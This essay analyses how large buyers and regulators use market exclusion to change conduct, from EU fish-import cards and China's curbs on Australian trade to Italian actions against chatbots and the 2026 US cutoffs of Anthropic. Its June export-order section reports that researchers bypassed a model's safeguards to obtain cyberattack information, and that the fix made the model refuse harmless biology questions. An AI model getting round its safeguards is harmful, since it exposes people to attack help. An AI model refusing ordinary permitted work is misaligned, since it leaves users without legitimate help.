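The European Union uses its market to influence how other governments police their fishing fleets. Under a 2008 regulation, fish can enter the EU only if the country whose flag the ship flies has certified the catch as legal (European Commission, 2019). If the Commission, the EU's executive, thinks a country's controls are too weak for its certificates to be trusted, it issues a formal warning, called a "yellow card". The country can keep exporting while it talks to the Commission. If it doesn't reform, the EU can give it a "red card" and stop buying its fish.

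The European Commission gave Thailand, one of the world's largest seafood exporters, a yellow card over illegal fishing in April 2015. Thailand passed a new fisheries law that year and began tracking its ships by satellite. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Thailand* (2019) lists remote monitoring and more robust inspections among the improvements. The Commission lifted the card in January 2019, announcing in *Commission lifts “yellow card” from Thailand for its actions against illegal fishing* (2019) that the country had dealt with the shortcomings in its legal and administrative systems.

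The EU threatened to ban Thai fish but never had to do it. The threat was believable because the EU had already banned fish from other countries, and specific because officials on both sides spent nearly four years discussing what Thailand still had to fix. The Thai Department of Fisheries' *EU Announced the Lifting of a Yellow Card for Thailand* (2019) says that the yellow card, the EU's formal warning, prompted Thailand to overhaul its whole fishing industry. A government celebrating the end of a dispute may well flatter the other side, but governments rarely volunteer that they acted under foreign pressure.

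Some of that pressure came from outside the EU. The United States put Thailand in the lowest category of its human-trafficking report in 2014, and journalists had documented forced labour on Thai boats. Thailand also had a military government, which could impose a costly law on shipowners more easily than an elected one. The card was probably necessary for reform on this scale, but it's hard to say whether it would have been enough on its own.

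Stop Illegal Fishing's *EU under fire after lifting threat to ban Thai seafood imports* (2019) reports campaigners' complaints that the Commission lifted the card too soon, while labour abuses continued, and that the decision misled consumers into thinking the abuses had stopped. But the regulation is about illegal fishing, and a country can certify a catch as legal without showing how the shipowner treated the crew. Once Thailand had met the condition as written, the EU could not easily have kept the card for a different reason without making its next warning less believable. The reforms also had to last without the threat, and in 2024 Thailand's House of Representatives took up bills to relax the 2015 law.

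Cambodia faced the same threat as Thailand, but the threat failed. The Commission warned Cambodia in November 2012, and the EU banned its fish in March 2014, along with fish from Belize and Guinea. The EU lifted Belize's ban within a year and Guinea's in 2016, but Cambodia's was still in force more than a decade later. Cambodia sold very little fish to the EU, so R was tiny. Much of the trouble also came from foreign-owned ships that flew the Cambodian flag, and their owners could register them somewhere else.

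### China and Australia, 2020 to 2024

China bought a third of Australia's exports in 2020, so by share of sales it was a far more powerful buyer than the EU was for Thailand. After the Australian government called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, China put tariffs on Australian barley and wine, used biosecurity rules against some beef and timber, and blocked coal, cotton and lobster with unannounced bans. Sales of several of these goods to China fell almost to zero.

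An early report summarised by Newswise put the lost revenue in China at A$23 billion a year if exports of the eight most clearly targeted goods stopped completely. It also found that new markets had generally not made up for the lost ones. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, put the affected exports at only about 1% of Australia's national product, roughly the same amount. It later judged that exporters had mostly sold the goods elsewhere, citing the Australian Productivity Commission's finding that the overall effect was barely more than a rounding error. The two sources differ mainly in what they measure, since the first figure is close to R and the later judgement concerns the loss that remained after replacement.

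The United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney tracked the goods separately, and its figures make up most of this table.

| Good | During the restrictions | After China reopened its market |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | Exports to Vietnam more than tripled between 2018 and 2022 | Vietnam still took 36% in 2023 |
| Coal | Japan and Europe bought more | China took 9% in 2023, down from 20% in 2019 |
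| Barley | The Middle East bought it, mostly as cheaper animal feed | 76% has gone to China |
| Wine | Total exports fell 30% between 2020 and 2022 | China lifted its tariffs in March 2024 |
| Lobster | Total exports fell 64% between 2019 and 2021 | China resumed imports in December 2024 |

Australian coal producers were lucky that Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 set off an energy crisis, which left importers in Japan and Europe needing whatever coal they could get. Barley growers found other buyers but had to sell at a discount, because 44% of what they had sold to China was malting quality, for which brewers pay a premium. They went back to the Chinese market as soon as it reopened. The serious losses were in wine and lobster, because the world already had too much wine and few other countries wanted Australian lobster in the quantities China had bought.

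China also left the most important goods unrestricted. Its steel mills depended on Australian iron ore, and the United States Studies Centre notes that restrictions on ore, natural gas or wool would have hurt China too. So a buyer with a third of the market could threaten only the trade in goods it could do without.

It was also unclear what Australia could do to end the restrictions. In November 2020 the Chinese embassy gave Australian journalists a list of 14 grievances, including laws against foreign interference, the exclusion of the Chinese company Huawei from Australia's 5G network and unfriendly press coverage. No Australian government could have satisfied the whole list, and China promised nothing in return for a partial concession, so a in the inequality was close to zero.

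Australians elected a new government in May 2022, and China began lifting the restrictions early in 2023. Australia suspended its WTO complaints as part of the settlement, and its ministers spoke more carefully about China, but it kept the policies that China had objected to. The United States Studies Centre calls the restrictions relatively unsuccessful and thinks they may have backfired by pushing some industries to diversify. It also suggests that China may have cared more about sending a message, in which case Australia's policy would not show whether the restrictions worked. The case is discouraging for anyone who wants to use restrictions to bring about a particular change in conduct.

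### Italy, ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has twice acted against a chatbot within weeks of it becoming widely popular or suffering a security failure. At the end of March 2023, shortly after a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. In response, OpenAI blocked access from Italy.

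Two weeks later the Garante published its release condition, which was unusually precise. According to Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), OpenAI had until 30 April to:

- publish a notice explaining how it processed data, and show it to Italians before they signed up;
- ask users to state their age, and turn away those who said they were too young;
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
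- let people object to the use of their data, and ask for false statements about them to be corrected or erased.

OpenAI had until the end of September to introduce a real age-verification system, and it also had to run a publicity campaign about the use of personal data.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. In a statement carried by ANSA (2023), the Garante said that OpenAI had given more information to users and non-users in Europe, and in some cases outside it, and had made it easier for them to exercise their rights. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* adds that OpenAI applied the changes across Europe. The changes included an online opt-out form and a "welcome back" page with links to the new policy.

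The timing makes it hard to attribute OpenAI's changes to anything but the order. OpenAI took specific measures from a set list by a set date, and the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that it would not have done so voluntarily. This is about as close as an AI case comes to meeting Pape's standard.

OpenAI has not said what compliance cost, but nothing on the list required it to retrain a model, delay one or give up a product. Most of the work was writing notices and building web forms. OpenAI could change its legal basis for training by revising a claim in a document, without stopping the training. The cost of complying, K, was probably trivial next to the loss of a national market, even a modest one. The potential loss, D, also extended beyond Italy. Regulators in Spain, Poland, France and Germany were opening their own investigations,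 and EU regulators set up a joint task force on ChatGPT that April, so OpenAI had good reason to settle before others followed Italy's example.

The Garante's quick provisional order changed OpenAI's conduct, but its slower final decision was overturned. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the court ruled on jurisdiction and did not clear OpenAI of the violations. OpenAI had opened an Irish subsidiary in February 2024, which made Ireland's regulator its main supervisor under EU data protection law. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no other European authority has issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch.

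The Chinese company DeepSeek behaved very differently. Its chatbot became world-famous in January 2025, and on 28 January the Garante asked what data it collected and where it stored them. The next day the app was missing from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, though Reuters found it still available in other EU countries and Britain. DeepSeek then told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Garante privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025) records that on 30 January the authority called this answer entirely unsatisfactory and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

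Italy's ban had little effect on DeepSeek. Longo reported at the time, in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, that people who had already installed the app could go on using it, as could anyone with a web browser. The Cross-Border Data Forum described the ban as still in force in March 2026. The chatbot was free, so DeepSeek lost very little revenue in Italy. It also publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so other companies can run the same models for Italian customers.

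A second Italian authority had better luck. The competition authority, which enforces consumer law, opened a case over "hallucinations", the false statements that chatbots present as fact. DeepSeek offered commitments and the authority accepted them in December 2025. GALA, an international network of advertising lawyers, lists them:

- a permanent banner in Italian, telling users to check the answers;
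- a further banner on legal, medical and financial questions;
- an Italian translation of its terms and conditions;
- work on reducing hallucinations, through better filtering of training data and further training.

The Italian Competition Authority (2026) closed its case against DeepSeek without finding that the company had broken the law. DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out its commitments. It maintained that no current technology prevents hallucinations entirely.

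The difference in what the two Italian regulators required would explain why DeepSeek satisfied one but ignored the Garante and would not admit that it operated in Italy. The banners and the translated terms and conditions cost next to nothing, and every AI developer already wants fewer hallucinations. Satisfying the Garante would have meant accepting that EU data protection law applied to DeepSeek, and probably answering similar questions from other European regulators about data stored in China. F in the inequality was therefore high for the Garante's demands.

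These changes worked in large part because they were all visible on a screen. Anyone in Italy could open ChatGPT and see whether the notice was there. The Garante did not ask OpenAI to test its models for dangerous capabilities, which would have been harder to confirm. DeepSeek's promise to reduce hallucinations is the only commitment on either list that concerns how a company builds its models, and it is the hardest to check.

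### Safety terms in public purchasing

A government can refuse to buy a system without banning it from the country. In April 2025 the White House budget office told US agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. AI is high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies were to stop using any high-impact system that did not meet these minimum practices within a year. In a companion memorandum, the office told agencies to put corresponding terms in their contracts. The EU has published voluntary model clauses for public buyers of AI.

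The most forceful US purchasing rule, set by an executive order of July 2025, requires language models sold to the government to be truthful and politically neutral, which has little to do with safety. If a vendor breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the system. A safety term could use the same design, which increases D by adding a penalty to the lost sale.

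Even a strict contract usually covers only the system the agency buys. A benefits office that tests its own screening software doesn't learn whether the developer tested its newest model for cyberattack abilities before releasing it to everyone else. To enforce the six-week test, the contract would have to limit the agency to developers that let outside evaluators test every major model before releasing it anywhere. Otherwise the developer can offer a separate government product, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, and follow the rule only for that product.

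The sums are also small. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to US agencies for $1 for the first year, and Google charged 47 cents. A contract that small gives a developer no reason to delay a major release. The developers presumably expected larger contracts later, and hoped that other customers would take the government's choice as a recommendation. A government might influence developers by threatening those prospects, provided it wanted the safety norm. But in its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon objected to limits that the company itself had set.

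### The European Commission's power over AI models

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission a much broader power. It covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many kinds of task. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

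Since then it has been able to demand documents and to evaluate a model itself, if necessary with access to the source code. If it finds a serious problem, it can discuss this with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers legally binding. It can also require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. A developer that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, that is up to $1.5 billion.

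This design avoids several weaknesses of the older cases. The Commission can run its own tests instead of trusting a developer's account of theirs. It can also accept binding commitments as a precise condition for lifting the exclusion, without waiting for 27 governments to agree. The fine matters most for a developer willing to lose the European market, but it could be difficult to collect from a company with no staff or assets in Europe.

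The Commission does not appear to have restricted any model in the first months of the new power. This is weak evidence about whether the threat works, since developers may have changed their conduct to avoid an investigation, and private discussions leave no public record. With no known restrictions to judge by, developers have to guess p. They have seen European privacy regulators open many investigations into ChatGPT and finish almost none. But the Commission has banned fish imports from whole countries, and the main job of its AI Office is to enforce these rules.

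A recall would also be only partly effective against a model with published weights, because anyone who has already downloaded the model can keep running it after the developer stops distributing it.

### Do a large market's rules spread?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels Effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules become global without a treaty. Chemical makers, for example, often follow EU rules everywhere because it is cheaper than running two production lines. If AI developers did the same with safety rules, the EU could change how they treat all of their users by threatening only their European sales.

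Bradford sets out five conditions. The market must be large, and its government must be able to enforce rules and must choose strict ones. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. The seller must also find it impractical to treat the market separately, which she calls non-divisibility. For AI, the EU meets the first four conditions reasonably well, although its enforcement is still largely untested, and whether it meets the fifth depends on the rule.

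A developer facing a strict EU rule has three options. It can follow the rule everywhere, at a cost W. It can keep a separate version or release schedule for the EU, at a cost S. Or it can leave the EU and lose its European profits, E. The rule spreads beyond the EU only if W is smaller than both S and E.

Suppose that waiting for the six-week test in the earlier example would cost the developer $0.7 billion in lost sales worldwide, and that a fifth of those sales are European. The developer can release the model at once everywhere else, wait six weeks in Europe and lose only $0.14 billion. S is far below W, so the rule doesn't spread. By the time the evaluators finish their test, people outside Europe have been using the model for six weeks, and anything dangerous the evaluators find is already available.

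A rule about training gives a different result. Suppose the EU required developers to keep certain information about biological weapons out of their training data. Following the rule everywhere might cost a developer $0.3 billion, while training a second model for the rest of the world might cost $1 billion. A developer that makes $2 billion in profit from Europe would follow the rule everywhere, but one that makes $0.1 billion there would leave the European market.

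Developers have used all of these options. OpenAI extended its Italian changes to the rest of Europe, and some of them beyond it, probably because maintaining one privacy form is easier than maintaining several. Google opened its Bard chatbot to most of the world in May 2023 but waited until July to offer it in the EU, after Ireland's regulator had asked for more information about privacy. Meta kept some of its 2024 models out of the EU. The licence for its Llama 3.2 models that handle images doesn't cover people or companies based there. DeepSeek removed its app from app stores in Italy but left it in those in France and Germany.

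European pressure over Meta's use of personal data changed its conduct only in Europe. In June 2024, under pressure from the Irish regulator, Meta agreed to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It resumed nearly a year later with clearer notices and better ways to object. The delay was a real change in conduct and more expensive than anything OpenAI did for Italy. But Meta could separate European posts from the rest, and it kept training on Americans' posts in the meantime.

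The tuna fleets split their market in a similar way. Under the fishing countries' own label, a crew can store tuna caught without killing dolphins in one tank and the rest of its catch in another, with paperwork that follows each batch to the shop. The US definition of "dolphin-safe" never became the global standard, even though the US was one of the largest markets for canned tuna.

Any worldwide effect of the AI Act is hard to separate from what developers were already doing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, but all three had already published their own safety frameworks. Meta refused to sign. Better evidence of a Brussels Effect would be a developer adopting a test or security measure because of the EU rule, then applying it to a model it never sold in Europe.

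## Two US government cutoffs of Anthropic in 2026

The US government shut Anthropic out of a market twice in 2026. First the Pentagon stopped buying Claude and barred its contractors from using it in military work, because Anthropic refused to lift two limits on how the armed forces could use it. Then the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic kept its two limits on military use and is still fighting the Pentagon in court. After the Commerce Department's ban, it changed its safeguards, and Fable 5 was back on sale within three weeks.

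The Commerce Department was trying to enforce a safety norm, while the Pentagon punished Anthropic for restrictions the company had set itself. The Pentagon dispute is still a good test of how hard a large buyer can push, and it shows that whoever has the leverage chooses which norm to enforce. A buyer strong enough to make a developer run a safety test can also try to make it remove a safeguard.

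### The Pentagon's demand

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

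In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal weapons alone, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

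Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and shut it out of work with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which can force companies to supply what the government considers essential, to get Claude without the limits. With these two threats, Hegseth treated Claude as both a danger to the military and indispensable. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

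President Trump announced the cutoff the next day at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He wrote that Anthropic would face civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help during the phase-out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) quoted him as calling the decision final.

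On 3 March Hegseth signed two formal designations under different laws. Two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days, by the start of September. The measures differed in what they prohibited and how they fared in court.

| Measure | What it prohibited | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | Use of Anthropic's technology by any federal agency | Blocked in March, ruled unlawful in August |
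| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | Blocked in March, ruled unlawful in August |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Supplying Claude for national security systems | Blocked in March, struck down in August |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Use of Claude in Pentagon systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon | Upheld in September, still in force |

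Hegseth's announcement was a secondary exclusion, a penalty on third parties that keep dealing with the target. A company that made boots for the army would have had to stop using Claude in its accounts department. The California court found that no law gave him this power. The designation that survived applies to contractors only in their work for the Pentagon, but it is unclear whether that includes a human resources tool that runs on Claude and indirectly supports a military contract. National Law Review, which raised this example, expects some contractors to drop Anthropic completely to be safe. A vague exclusion can therefore lose the target more business than the rule forbids.

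### Reliable supply or retaliation

The Pentagon's case is that it needs a reliable supplier. A military that builds an AI model into its operations has to know that the model will do everything the contract allows, even in the middle of a war. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in a memo on 2 March that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during operations. He later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that officials would need to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei told the Pentagon before the cutoff that the company did not object to that use.

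The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could access a model already running on military systems. But Anthropic still trains every new version, so an upgrade could add a restriction that isn't in the contract. *Judge* (Huamani, 2026) reported that government lawyers argued a model is too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate as it would a piece of hardware. Thayer wrote for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objected to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, 2026). Michael has also said that the Pentagon's suppliers include weapons makers, who can't do their work with a tool whose terms forbid weapons development (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

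Anthropic says the government was retaliating against it for its public views on AI safety. The two limits had been in force the whole time the Pentagon was vetting the company, praising Claude and expanding its use, and officials recorded no supply chain risk before 2 March 2026. Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute had reached the newspapers, and carried out the threat the day after Amodei's public statement. In his announcement, he accused Anthropic of arrogance and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because of the company's hostility in the press. The Pentagon could have ended the contract instead, and Amodei had offered to help it do so.

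Anthropic also argued that officials didn't behave as if they feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, other officials discussed how to use Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws in software.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the § 3252 designation on 26 March. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on 8 April to suspend the § 4713 designation. The court expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm, but called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).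 It gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its AI suppliers during the US war with Iran, which had begun within days of the dispute.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied the company a chance to respond first. She also found that § 3252 didn't apply, because it concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and nobody had shown that Anthropic was one.

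The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. Section 4713 is broader, because it covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that training Claude to refuse certain tasks manipulates its design. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" in light of the surrounding words, which describe hostile or deceptive acts, and warned that the government could now designate any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked.

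The rulings interpret differently worded laws, so their readings of those laws are compatible, but they conflict on retaliation. The D.C. Circuit majority saw no link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion. It concluded that the failed contract talks caused the exclusion, because the Pentagon had tolerated the advocacy for years and kept pursuing the relationship. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical account of the decision, calls the majority's conclusion inconsistent with Lin's findings.

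It is hard to tell which court is right about motive, because Anthropic refused the clause and publicly criticised it at the same time. A developer that had refused quietly would be a better test. Officials' anger fits both explanations, since people also get angry when a supplier rejects their terms. Concern about reliable supply is a good explanation for removing Claude from the Pentagon's own systems, but it doesn't explain well why the federal housing finance regulator had to stop using it or why a military contractor couldn't use it for unrelated work.

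On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full courts rarely agree to such requests, but Morse thinks the D.C. Circuit probably will, because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

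### What the Pentagon's cutoff cost

The contract was a small part of Anthropic's business. Spread over two years, $200 million is at most $100 million a year. Particle News, a news aggregator, put Anthropic's annualized revenue at roughly $14 billion in February, so losing the whole contract would have cost the company about 0.7% of its revenue. Lost sales to civilian agencies would add to that figure.

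Anthropic stood to lose much more revenue from its other customers. It told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon. If that estimate was roughly right, most of D, the loss after replacement, came from the secondary exclusion rather than from losing the Pentagon, which was a minor customer.

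Only part of this loss is documented. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth several million dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its non-military work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the cutoff meant for them. Trade associations told the court that their members had seen contracts cancelled and partnerships frozen, but the court's account of their brief gives no amounts. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a warning in the prospectus that customers may delay or forgo purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

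By October, Anthropic was saying that the blacklisting had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* points out that this is the company's own estimate. A company in a lawsuit has reason to estimate high, and the individual losses on record add up to far less, although they don't include customers that quietly decided against Claude.

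Particle News reports that Anthropic's annual revenue rate reached $47 billion by late May, more than three times the February figure. The cutoff could still have reduced Anthropic's revenue. For example, if the rate would have reached a hypothetical $50 billion without the cutoff, the company was losing $3 billion a year. The D.C. Circuit similarly doubted the harm to Anthropic's reputation because investors valued the company at over $900 billion, but a company with a high valuation can still lose a lot in one part of its business.

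The loss may also have been smaller than a full cutoff would have caused. Anthropic was short of compute and could resell the capacity that departing customers freed. A month after the announcements, Lin's injunction stopped their broadest parts. The revenue figures therefore reflect a partial cutoff during a shortage of Anthropic's product, and a developer with spare capacity and no injunction might have lost much more.

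The Pentagon had to replace Claude too. It said in mid-June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and would no longer depend on one provider, according to Fortune (2026). The move took a little over three months, during which the Pentagon used Claude in the war with Iran. The court also cited news reports from April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos.

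OpenAI made Anthropic easier to replace by signing its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the cutoff. Hegseth's January policy required the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so OpenAI presumably accepted it. The agreement was also supposed to include a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Amodei runs a competing company, so his judgment wasn't neutral, but it isn't clear which uses the safety layer would prevent. Hegseth had told Anthropic that his other vendors never raised its concerns, though some of their employees shared them. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google staff acting in their personal capacities.

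The cutoff had not changed Anthropic's position by late November. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, because it wouldn't allow the uses the Pentagon needed.

### The June export order

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5, available only to selected users, is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. Researchers at Amazon then used Fable 5 to obtain information about carrying out a cyberattack, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, wrote that the Commerce Department reportedly acted after Amazon reported this technique to the government, and that the White House worried about China getting access to the model. Amazon supplies Anthropic with compute and competes with it, but found the problem as a user of the model.

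The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It required Anthropic to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, wherever they lived, including the company's own foreign employees. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

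The order was not public. Hengesbaugh, in *Thought for the week*, inferred that it rested at least partly on the Export Administration Regulations, which treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States as a "deemed export". The letter that ended the restrictions supports his inference. Under the letter, exports and deemed exports of the models no longer required a licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

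Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Based on what officials had told it, Anthropic understood that the technique involved asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. It said that the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It argued that applying this standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer could prevent every bypass.

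The two sides then negotiated. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed a limited group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both models. Fable 5 was back on sale the next day.

Anthropic had built a new classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the reported technique. ICTbusiness' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* reports that it blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. Fable 5 now passed some cybersecurity questions to the weaker Opus 4.8. Users soon complained that it refused basic biology questions and handled some coding tasks worse than before. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks and address them proactively. He had earlier said the company had committed to working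 with the government on standards for security assessments.

It's less clear that the models became much safer. According to Anthropic's account in ICTbusiness, government researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic might also have blocked the technique without an order, since it had already said it monitored for successful bypasses and tried to shut them down quickly. By Pape's standard, the order probably deserves credit for how fast and how strictly Anthropic acted and for the promises that came with the fix, but perhaps not for the fix itself.

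None of the accounts gives a figure for the sales lost during those 18 days. Anthropic kept some of the revenue because many customers could switch to Opus 4.8. The longer-term loss may be larger. Hengesbaugh advised companies to plan for AI models becoming unavailable and to consider spreading their work across several. A customer that has done so can leave Anthropic more easily if there is another cutoff. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the government could take similar action again (Reuters, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026).

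### Why Anthropic refused once and complied once

Under the inequality introduced earlier, a target complies when K + F is less than a × p × D. For both disputes, the evidence gives only a rough idea of each quantity.

| Quantity | Pentagon's demand | Commerce Department's order |
|---|---|---|
| K, the cost of complying | Two limits that Anthropic considered essential to its purpose | A new classifier and more refusals of harmless requests |
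| F, the cost of inviting further demands | Probably high, since Anthropic would have accepted every lawful use in advance | Moderate, since Anthropic promised continuing cooperation on security |
| D, the loss after replacement | A small contract, and perhaps billions in other business | Sales of its two best models, growing every day |
| p, the chance that the sender acts | High, though courts might narrow the cutoff | 1, because the order was already in force |
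| a, the chance that complying ends the matter | Doubtful | Unclear at first, higher once the two sides were working on a fix |

K explains much of the difference. Accepting the Pentagon's clause would have taken almost no work, since the two limits were terms in a contract. But Anthropic thought it would lose a lot by dropping them. It told the court that doing so would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and it may also have worried about losing employees and customers who cared about the limits. By contrast, the Commerce Department wanted Anthropic to do more of something it already did.

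The value of *a* in the Pentagon's dispute is harder to judge. Hegseth's original demand specified one clause to sign and a deadline to the minute. But Trump announced the ban before the deadline and wrote that the government would never do business with Anthropic again. Government lawyers later said the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would secretly alter Claude regardless of the contract. Lin took this as a concession that signing on 27 February wouldn't have saved the company. Michael's friendly email of 4 March suggests otherwise, and Lin also thought the government might have made a quiet deal after punishing Anthropic in public.

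Because of this uncertainty, we can't infer the strength of Anthropic's convictions from its refusal. Suppose the company expected to lose $3 billion and put p at 0.9. If a was 0.8, the threshold was $2.16 billion, so the two limits must have been worth more than that to Anthropic. If a was only 0.3, the threshold was $0.81 billion, and a much less committed company might also have refused. Anthropic may also have expected the courts to strike down part of the cutoff, as they did, which would have lowered its estimate of D.

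In June, Anthropic had to decide whether to suspend access and whether to change its safeguards. It had little choice about suspending access, because the order had the force of law. It could still have refused to change its safeguards and challenged the order in court, as it had done with the Pentagon's, but its best models would have stayed offline during the case. The Pentagon case took more than five months to reach a judgment in California and more than six in Washington. A similar delay would have kept Fable 5 off the market for much of its useful life.

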